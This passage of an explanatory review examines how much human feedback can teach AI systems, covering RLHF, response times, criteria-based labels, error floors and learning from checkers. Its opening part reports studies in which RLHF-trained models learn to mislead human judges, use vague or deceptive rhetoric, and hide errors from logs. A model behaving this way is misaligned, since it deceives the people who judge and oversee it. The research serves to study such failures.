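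They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer setup but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original authors, who say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. They also say shortening inputs is common among teams without the computing power to process long ones.

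Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judging, so the human measurements still stand. People who had the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after training. But the error rates are probably poor estimates of what RLHF does when both models can read the passage. They fit the theory better as an extreme case of a judge who sees too little. The programming result may be more reliable. Its setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

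*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase the paper gives as 48%. In a marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

### What does a better view cost?

If the CUDA log recorded every error regardless of the agent's settings, a normal attempt would get the best rating and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. But real logs can run to thousands of lines, and judges may overlook some of what they contain. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments that take more effort, based on everything that happened, with many easier ones based on part of it. Judges could also question the agent, but developers would then need a way to check that its answers match the information it has,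 a problem that was still unsolved when Lang and colleagues wrote.

Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when people give their ratings. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice until the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which the judge sees a simulated outcome of following the advice before rating the conversation. The judge no longer has to predict the outcome, but somebody has to build the simulator, and any mistakes in it carry over into the feedback.

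Giving judges more time is expensive at the scale of RLHF. If judges had spent ten minutes on each of two answers per prompt for InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, they would have worked 11,000 hours, more than five years for one full-time person. In the reading task, three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answer to each question, a process Wen and colleagues consider too expensive for large-scale training. Giving the models the full text also takes substantial computing. Each of Chandna's training runs used eight data-center graphics processors for about three days.

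Software can help judges by writing test cases or pointing out flaws, but Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors. They tested one detector, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to identify wrong programs. In earlier work, it was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

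## Can richer feedback supply what a choice leaves out?

A judge who picks one of two answers to a tax question takes some time to decide and usually has a reason. Developers can record the time and the reason. They can also ask how much better the chosen answer is, or select comparisons where they can't already predict the judge's choice. Each of these can add something that the choice leaves out, but none works in every case.

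### Response time

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Response time can therefore indicate the strength of a preference, and recording it takes no extra effort from the judge.

The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology describes a decision as a gradual buildup of evidence. After $\tau$ seconds, the evidence in favor of answer A is

$$E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau),$$

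where $v$ is the strength of the preference for A over B and $B(\tau)$ is random noise. The judge picks A when the evidence reaches a threshold $a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. A more cautious judge has a higher threshold, and so decides more slowly but more consistently.

Choices in this model follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score gap of $2av$. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the gap also equals

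$$2av = 2a^2 \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}.$$

Suppose judges need 10 seconds on average when two answers are equally good, which makes $a^2$ equal to 10.

| Score gap | Judges who pick the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 s |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 s |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8 s |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.5 s |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 1.3 s |

A hundred judges would probably all pick the same answer whether the gap was 8 points or 16, but their average decision times would differ by a factor of two. The formula needs averages because a single quick decision may be due to noise.

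*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied this idea to a *bandit* problem, in which a learner has a limited budget for finding the best option. In its example, shoppers skip most of the products an online store recommends, so a skip alone reveals little about how much they dislike a product, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike. In simulations based on three real datasets, using response times made the learner less likely to pick the wrong option. Response times helped most when preferences were strong.

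Most collections of human preferences contain each pair only once, so there are no repeated decisions to average. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, handle this by first fitting a rough estimate of the gap, $\tilde r$, and a prediction of the average decision time, $t$, for each pair. They then look for the gap $r$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Y - (T-t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2\right],$$

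where $Y$ is the choice and $T$ is the actual time. The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted time. Suppose the predicted times are 10% too long and the rough gaps are 10% too large. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time would give a gap that is 9% too small, while this method gives one that is 0.9% too large.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the researchers prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the system learns from choices alone, and much more slowly if it also uses response times. By their formulas, one timed choice is worth about 1.2 untimed choices when the gap is 1 point, 7 when it is 4 and 190 when it is 8. These figures assume that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that developers know how cautious the judges are.

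### What else affects response time?

A judge's response time also includes time spent reading. If one pair of answers takes 30 seconds to read and another takes 90, that difference can easily obscure a few seconds of decision time. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text, and show that small errors in the assumed reading time do little harm. Their result is less reassuring for long answers, where a judge may start deciding halfway through. Interruptions such as a phone call also lengthen the response time, which can make a strong preference look weak.

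Response time doesn't reveal a mistake that the judge missed. A judge who overlooks a serious error in one of two tax answers may choose as slowly as if the answers were nearly equal.

Disagreement causes a different problem. If half the judges prefer A by 8 points and half prefer B by 8, the average choice is 0, and so is the estimated gap. But the judges take only 2.5 seconds instead of 10, so a quick, evenly split vote could indicate strong disagreement. Developers would need a model that lets judges differ to use this information, but Sawarni and colleagues assume that all judges share one reward function.

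*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the effect of reading speed and distractions by using only the order of response times within groups of similar decisions, such as one judge's choices between texts of similar complexity. If a judge picks A over C in 4 seconds and A over B in 9, training favors a larger gap between A and C than between A and B. This suggests that B is better than C, although nobody compared them. A long phone call during a decision can do only limited damage, because it just moves that decision to the end of its group.

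In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match standard Bradley–Terry training. The researchers also tested it on language data, where they measured preference strength by agreement between judges instead of response time.

Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) used response times to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining the model. They tested GPT-2, an early language model, on simulated choices and on data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy, with 16 examples per person for the food data.

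| Data | Person | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | Different from those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food | Similar to those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food | Different from those in training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with unfamiliar kinds of people, but the gain was much smaller with real choices than with simulated ones. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer network, which applies a fixed linear rule to the examples, cannot adapt to such people from choices alone. They call such adaptation fundamentally impossible, but the proof only shows a limit of that network. Under the Bradley–Terry model, enough varied choices by one person determine the score gaps.

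The evidence that response times help is encouraging, but it comes mostly from simulations, images and simple choices, such as between foods. Comparing two long answers is a much less controlled task, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response time may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

### Asking which option is better, and in what way

Suppose one robot puts toast on a plate with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. A judge asked which attempt is better overall must weigh hygiene against success, and the recorded choice doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

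In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let judges name their own criteria, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and pick the better attempt on each. A single reward model takes the recording and the criterion's name as input, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean similar things. The policy then learns which actions go with high and low scores on each criterion. When the robot is working, the developers request high scores on the criteria they care about.

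The researchers tested this method on a real robot arm with four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, serving toast and setting a table. On average, it did 38 percentage points better than the next-best method, with 20 trials per method. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also ran simulated tests in which the judges' overall preferences and their preferences on separate criteria came to the same number of comparisons.

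| Simulated test | Overall preference | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects in the right containers, in order | 79% success | 84% success |
| Put a nut on the right peg quickly | 0.73 throughput | 1.19 throughput |
| Use the same policy for the left peg | 0.74 throughput | 1.24 throughput |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, but the peg results are much clearer. The original demonstrations showed fast movements only to the left peg and slow ones to the right. The policy learned speed and destination separately, so it could combine them and move quickly to the right peg.

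Judges took about 50% less time per label with separate criteria because they watched each pair of videos only once. But in the toast task they gave about five labels per pair (1,477 labels for 295 pairs). If each label takes half as long as an overall preference, labeling a pair takes about two and a half times as long.

Feedback on separate criteria reveals some of the judge's reasons, but it doesn't show how to trade one criterion against another. If folding shorts faster makes them more crooked, someone still has to decide how much crookedness to accept for more speed. Judges also can't name a criterion they haven't noticed.

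### Can a grade be worse than a choice?

A judge could also mark an answer as "slightly better" or "much better". This seems certain to add information, but Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, show that it can make a ranking less accurate. In their model, a positive grade $k$ means that A is better, a negative one means that B is better, and a larger number means a stronger preference. The chance of each grade is

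$$P(k) \propto \exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma) + \psi(k)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the true gap between A and B, $\phi$ determines how the gap affects which one the judge prefers, and $\psi$ determines how common mild and extreme grades are.

The researchers compare two simple ways to rank A and B: adding up the grades, or ignoring their size and counting wins. They prove that counting wins is more likely to give the right order once there are enough comparisons, and that its relative advantage keeps growing.

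Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, and every judge rates the strength of their preference from 1 to 5 at random. With 101 randomly chosen judges, counting votes puts B first about 2% of the time, while adding up the ratings does so about 3% of the time, because a few judges who give 5s can outweigh a larger number who give 1s.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the gap affects which answer the judge prefers but not how strong a grade the judge gives it, so the strength is pure noise. If people give stronger grades when they care more, the grades contain information that the choices lack. In the earlier example of 60 people who slightly prefer A and 40 who strongly prefer B, honest grades could show that B has the higher average utility.

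Xu and colleagues also tested the two methods on movie ratings. They used 70% of the comparisons between movies to predict which movie people would prefer in the other 30%. Counting wins was significantly more accurate. But a majority vote is well suited to predicting more votes, so the grades may still have contained information about strength.

Before paying for grades, developers could check whether they predict anything that the choices don't. For example, judges who give an answer a 5 should be less likely to change their minds when they see the same pair again.

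### Choosing a better question

Recording more about each choice won't help if the question is uninformative. A learner can use the formula from the first section to estimate how many bits a question will yield before asking it. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two goals, "use the left socket" and "use the nearest socket", and the judge answers according to the true goal 90% of the time.

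If both clips end in a socket that is both leftmost and nearest, the two goals predict the same answer, so the question yields 0 bits. If one clip ends in the left socket and the other in the nearest, the robot can't predict the answer, and the question yields

$$1 - \big(-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\big) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

If the judge picks the left socket, the robot becomes 90% sure of that goal, and asking again would yield only 0.21 bits.

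This method can fail if the robot starts out confident and wrong. Suppose misleading demonstrations have made it 95% sure that the goal is the nearest socket. It then expects to gain only 0.12 bits of information from the question that would correct it, so it may ask about something else.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for teachers who can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot infers from the demonstrations which features the teacher neglected. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its conclusions about the person, and assumes that unrelated objects, such as an apple, don't matter. The most informative questions are then usually about the neglected features.

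In simulations of two tasks, the robot's score after five questions was 13.0% higher on average than with the standard method. The largest gain in any one case was 30.8%.

The researchers also had the robot tell people which feature to focus on. In a study of 12 people, the corrected starting point and these explanations each improved what the robot learned, and using both worked better than using either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to find them itself.

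Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In some simulations, the explanations helped at first but lowered the score as the questions continued, because the answers no longer showed how to balance the neglected feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature, and another preferred to do the balancing. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this. The robot also needs a list of possible features at the start and can't ask about any others.

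### Combining different kinds of feedback

Merker and colleagues use demonstrations and comparisons to update the same estimate of the reward, and the same approach can include corrections and spoken instructions. One way to put them all on a common scale is to treat each as a choice from a set of options. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the reward for option $c$, the chance that a person chooses it is

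$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{r(c')}}.$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, $C$ contains every movement the teacher could have made. For a correction, it contains every way the person could have pushed the robot, including not pushing it at all. For an instruction, it contains everything the person might have said.

The calculation goes wrong if the robot is wrong about which options the person had. Suppose an operator moves slowly in ten demonstrations because the video is delayed, but the robot assumes that moving fast was just as easy. It considers two possibilities, that the operator prefers slow movement by 1 point or fast movement by 1 point. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of "slow" by 2.7, so after ten the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

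Suppose the same person watches five pairs of videos and prefers the faster robot each time. When the robot combines these comparisons with the demonstrations, the odds still favor "slow" by 148 to 1. But if it accounts for the operator being unable to move fast, the demonstrations provide no evidence about speed, and the odds favor "fast" by 148 to 1.

Developers therefore need to know what else the teacher could have done, which a recording doesn't show. Assuming the teacher had too few options is also a mistake. If the operator could have moved fast but slowed down because the mug was full, a robot that assumes slow movement was the only option won't learn that the full mug was the reason for moving slowly.

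## Do these losses limit how good a learner can become?

A robot can't learn how hard to push from recordings that don't include force, and a reward model can't learn a reason that no judge gave. Two preprints from the first section claim more generally that learning from people leaves errors that no amount of data or computing power will remove. Their central argument is sound for a learner that has no other source of information about the task, but most learners have one.

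### The argument for an error floor

Rodriguez Dominguez assumes that everything the learner finds out about the true target comes through human signals, and that training finds the rule that fits those signals best. The main theorem also assumes that this rule falls short of the best possible one by some amount γ. It concludes that, even with unlimited data,

$$\text{excess error} \ge \gamma > 0.$$

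The conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption. If the best imitation of people's judgments is worse than the truth by γ, a learner that imitates them perfectly will also be worse by γ. We want to know when such a gap exists.

Another theorem in the paper covers a case in which two different truths lead people to give the same signal. Suppose a judge approves a tax answer whether or not the law allows the deduction, and the law allows it 70% of the time. A learner with only these approvals can do no better than to assume the deduction is always legal, and it will be wrong 30% of the time.

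The paper's theorem about RLHF is wrong as stated. According to the theorem, if judges overrate some policies more than others, training always selects a policy that isn't truly best. But a bias does harm only if it changes which option ranks first. Suppose answer A is worth 2 points and B is worth 1, and judges overrate only A, by 1 point. RLHF still picks A, the better answer.

### How much feedback fits through the channel?

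Cao derives a lower bound on the learner's remaining uncertainty from the number of bits that feedback can carry. Suppose a wall has 16 sockets and the teacher is equally likely to want any of them. The robot starts with $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of uncertainty, and feedback that carries $C$ bits leaves at least $4 - C$ bits.

Let $e$ be the chance that the robot picks the wrong socket. Someone who knows the robot's choice needs at most 1 bit to learn whether it is right and, if it is wrong, at most 4 more to learn the correct socket. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $1 + 4e$, which gives

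$$4 - C \le 1 + 4e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \ge 1 - \frac{C+1}{4}.$$

This is a form of *Fano's inequality*. For $M$ equally likely targets, $\log_2 M$ replaces the 4. If the teacher says only "left half" or "right half", $C$ is 1 and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 50%. The robot actually has to guess among eight sockets, so it is wrong 87.5% of the time. The inequality can therefore be quite loose.

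Cao's bound doesn't rule out learning from many small hints, even though the number of training examples doesn't appear in it. In this model, every message concerns a new target, as if the teacher chose a different socket each time. If the teacher keeps the same socket in mind and answers four yes-or-no questions about it, the robot gets all 4 bits and the floor disappears. Many of the things people want from a chatbot stay the same from one comparison to the next, so information about them can accumulate over thousands of noisy comparisons.

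The bound also assumes that the context gives no information about the target. If the cable reaches only four sockets, the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and the same hint lets it choose correctly half the time. Pretraining can help similarly by making some goals much more likely than others before any feedback arrives.

Cao suggests that once training has used up the useful information in the feedback, further training fits the feedback's quirks, which might help explain why models flatter their users. That is plausible, but the paper has no experiments.

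### A floor that repetition can't remove

More messages don't help if they would be the same under every possible goal. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies this problem when a language model labels data by following written instructions. In one example, the model has to label comments "toxic" or "safe", but the instructions don't mention sarcasm. The designer may want "toxic" to include sarcastic attacks, or only literal insults.

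Suppose 10% of comments are sarcastic attacks and the labels don't depend on which reading the designer has in mind. However the learner classifies a sarcastic attack, it is wrong under exactly one reading. Its error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least 10%, so at least one is 5% or more. Flipping a coin for each sarcastic attack achieves 5% under both, and more labels wouldn't allow a better guarantee.

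Anahtarci also measured this kind of ambiguity in Qwen 2.5-3B, a small language model, by checking how often it gave more than one label a reasonably high probability. The floor was above zero with one prompt but zero with a paraphrase of it. The two readings the study supplied also failed a check needed to connect the model's uncertainty to consistent interpretations. The measured floor therefore describes one model and one prompt, and may not reflect what people find ambiguous.

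### Do experiments show a floor?

Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on human preferences, then added a second signal, the probability that another small language model assigned to each answer. On new pairs of answers, the reward models matched human preferences 39.9–44.1% of the time without the second signal and 44.0–46.5% with the best mixture of the two. Both ranges are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so these results can't show how much a competent learner could get from human preferences.

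If there is a floor, accuracy should also plateau as the dataset grows. From 2,000 to 16,000 training pairs, the largest model's accuracy with human labels alone rose from 34.9% to 45.7%, and the other two models also improved. With 8,000 pairs, all three did slightly better without the second signal.

In a test with math problems, choosing by the human-only score identified the correct one of two solutions 69.6% of the time, and adding the second signal raised this to 100%. But the second signal was whether the solution matched the answer key, so that result was guaranteed.

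Neither preprint shows how high the floor is for any real system.

### Where else can a learner get information?

Rodriguez Dominguez also proves that a second source can lower the floor if it adds information about the target, and removes the floor if it determines the target completely. Pretraining is often such a source. A judge who doesn't know a tax rule can't teach it by choosing between answers, but the rule may be in the model's pretraining text. People wrote most of that text, so pretraining frees the model from the limits of one group of judges but leaves it dependent on human knowledge.

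Physical practice can reveal facts that no teacher knew or recorded, such as the angle at which a plug goes in most easily. π∗0.6 still relied partly on people during practice, because they marked its attempts.

Simulation makes practice cheaper, and it can reveal workable forces that no camera recorded, as in Paliwal's experiments with robot hands. The information about those forces comes from the physics that engineers wrote into the simulator, so if the simulated plug is less slippery than the real one, the robot may learn a grip that is too weak.

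In math and programming, software can compare a final answer with a known one or run a program against tests. Somebody may still have to write the answer key, but it doesn't need to contain the reasoning that written solutions leave out. However, the software can miss errors that the tests don't cover.

### Learners that beat their teachers

A learner can sometimes beat all its teachers without any outside source of information. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They used a low *temperature*, which makes a model favor its most probable move instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes. The best move is then the most common one, so a model that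 always plays the most common move will always find it.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

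This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the hundred experts together supplied the information that each one lacked. The learner's limit depends on what all the records contain, so it can be far above the level of the best teacher.

If most experts share a mistake, the most common answer is wrong. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if experts write mainly about what they know, because lawyers then supply most of the text about law. A model may also combine facts from different people. For example, one expert might know which city an architect was born in, and another which country that city is in.

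Practice can take a learner further. The four-legged robot in Tagor's maze tests did slightly better than its demonstrator after practicing. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) recalls the classic examples, DeepMind's Go and Atari systems, which quickly became far better than people. In both cases the game itself provided the score. But the skill was narrow, and one system that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

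Language models can learn from a checker in much the same way. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters on 7,500 grade-school math problems. In one condition, the model imitated correct solutions, and in the other, it wrote four solutions per problem and got a reward when the final answer was right. To see how small a change would be enough, they trained only a handful of new parameters and left the original model unchanged.

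| Parameters trained | Imitating solutions | Practicing with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Imitation worked much better with at least a million trained parameters, so the table shows an advantage for practice when the changes to the model are very small. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In another setup, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% after practice with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The model may also have seen similar problems during pretraining.

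Across six math tests, most of them harder, practice that adjusted 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from a checker that it doesn't learn from imitation with the same number of parameters. It doesn't show that the model is better at math than the people it learned from, because the researchers didn't test any people.

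### How much does a pass or a fail teach?

One objection to learning this way is that each attempt provides very little information. If the learner passes with probability $p$, the average information in the result is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
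| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

As with comparisons, a learner gains little information from results it can predict. Suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers. Marking one guess right or wrong gives the learner 0.08 bits on average, while showing it the right answer gives 6.64 bits, about 82 times as much.

For long tasks the difference is far greater. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining, but that a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single mark. Imitating a text of that length could supply about 30,000 bits, compared with at most 1 from the mark. The Initiative cautions that these are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information it receives.

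A demonstration conveys more information than right-or-wrong feedback when the learner has to acquire something arbitrary. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports that 60 small training runs on memorizing a random number matched the gap that information theory predicts. One demonstration of a number between 1 and 1,024 supplies all 10 bits, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 guesses on average.

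Prior knowledge doesn't help a learner guess a random number, but pretraining does help it solve math problems. A model that solves one problem in a million gets about 0.00002 bits from each mark. If pretraining raises its pass rate to 50%, it gets about 47,000 times as much. Imitation and practice work well together because imitation makes the learner good enough for its successes and failures to be informative.

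The number of bits also doesn't show how useful they are. Many of the bits in a written solution concern its wording, such as whether it begins with "Let the squares be" or "Suppose the squares are". Nothing marks which details matter, so imitation trains the learner on all of them. A pass-or-fail grade depends only on the result. Morris and colleagues argue that over many attempts, the features that lead to success add up while irrelevant ones cancel out.

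Their experiment shows how little a model may need to store. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the set, so the marks supplied at most 90,000 bits. The 13 trained parameters took up only 208 bits. A change that small could hardly teach a model arithmetic from scratch, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill and that practice taught it to use that skill more reliably.

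Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt, for instance by giving partial credit. In a comment on the Dwarkesh podcast's website, a reader pointed out that AlphaGo's network learned to imitate the results of its own search, which provided hundreds of bits per game.

The cost of computation may limit practice before a lack of information does. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the data on this are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

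### Better skills don't reveal what people want

A checker for the charger lesson could measure whether the plug has power. With enough practice, a robot might become faster and more reliable than its teacher. But the robot would also get full marks for using a socket that the teacher wanted to keep free, or for leaving the cable across a doorway. Further practice wouldn't correct these mistakes, because it would only make the robot better at getting power to the plug.

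The error-floor theorems apply equally to both kinds of missing information, because their target can be either a fact or what the designer wants. A learner can discover facts about plugs without asking anyone, but it can't run an experiment on comments to find out whether the designer meant sarcasm to count as toxic. It may learn from pretraining what most people mean by "toxic", which is a useful starting point, but this designer may want something else.

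The 5% floor in that example disappears if the designer answers one question about sarcasm. This works only if somebody thinks to ask and the designer can recognize the cases that matter. For example, a client whose chatbot knows more tax law than any of its teachers can say that avoiding a fine matters more than saving money, but may be unable to tell which of the chatbot's answers risk a fine.
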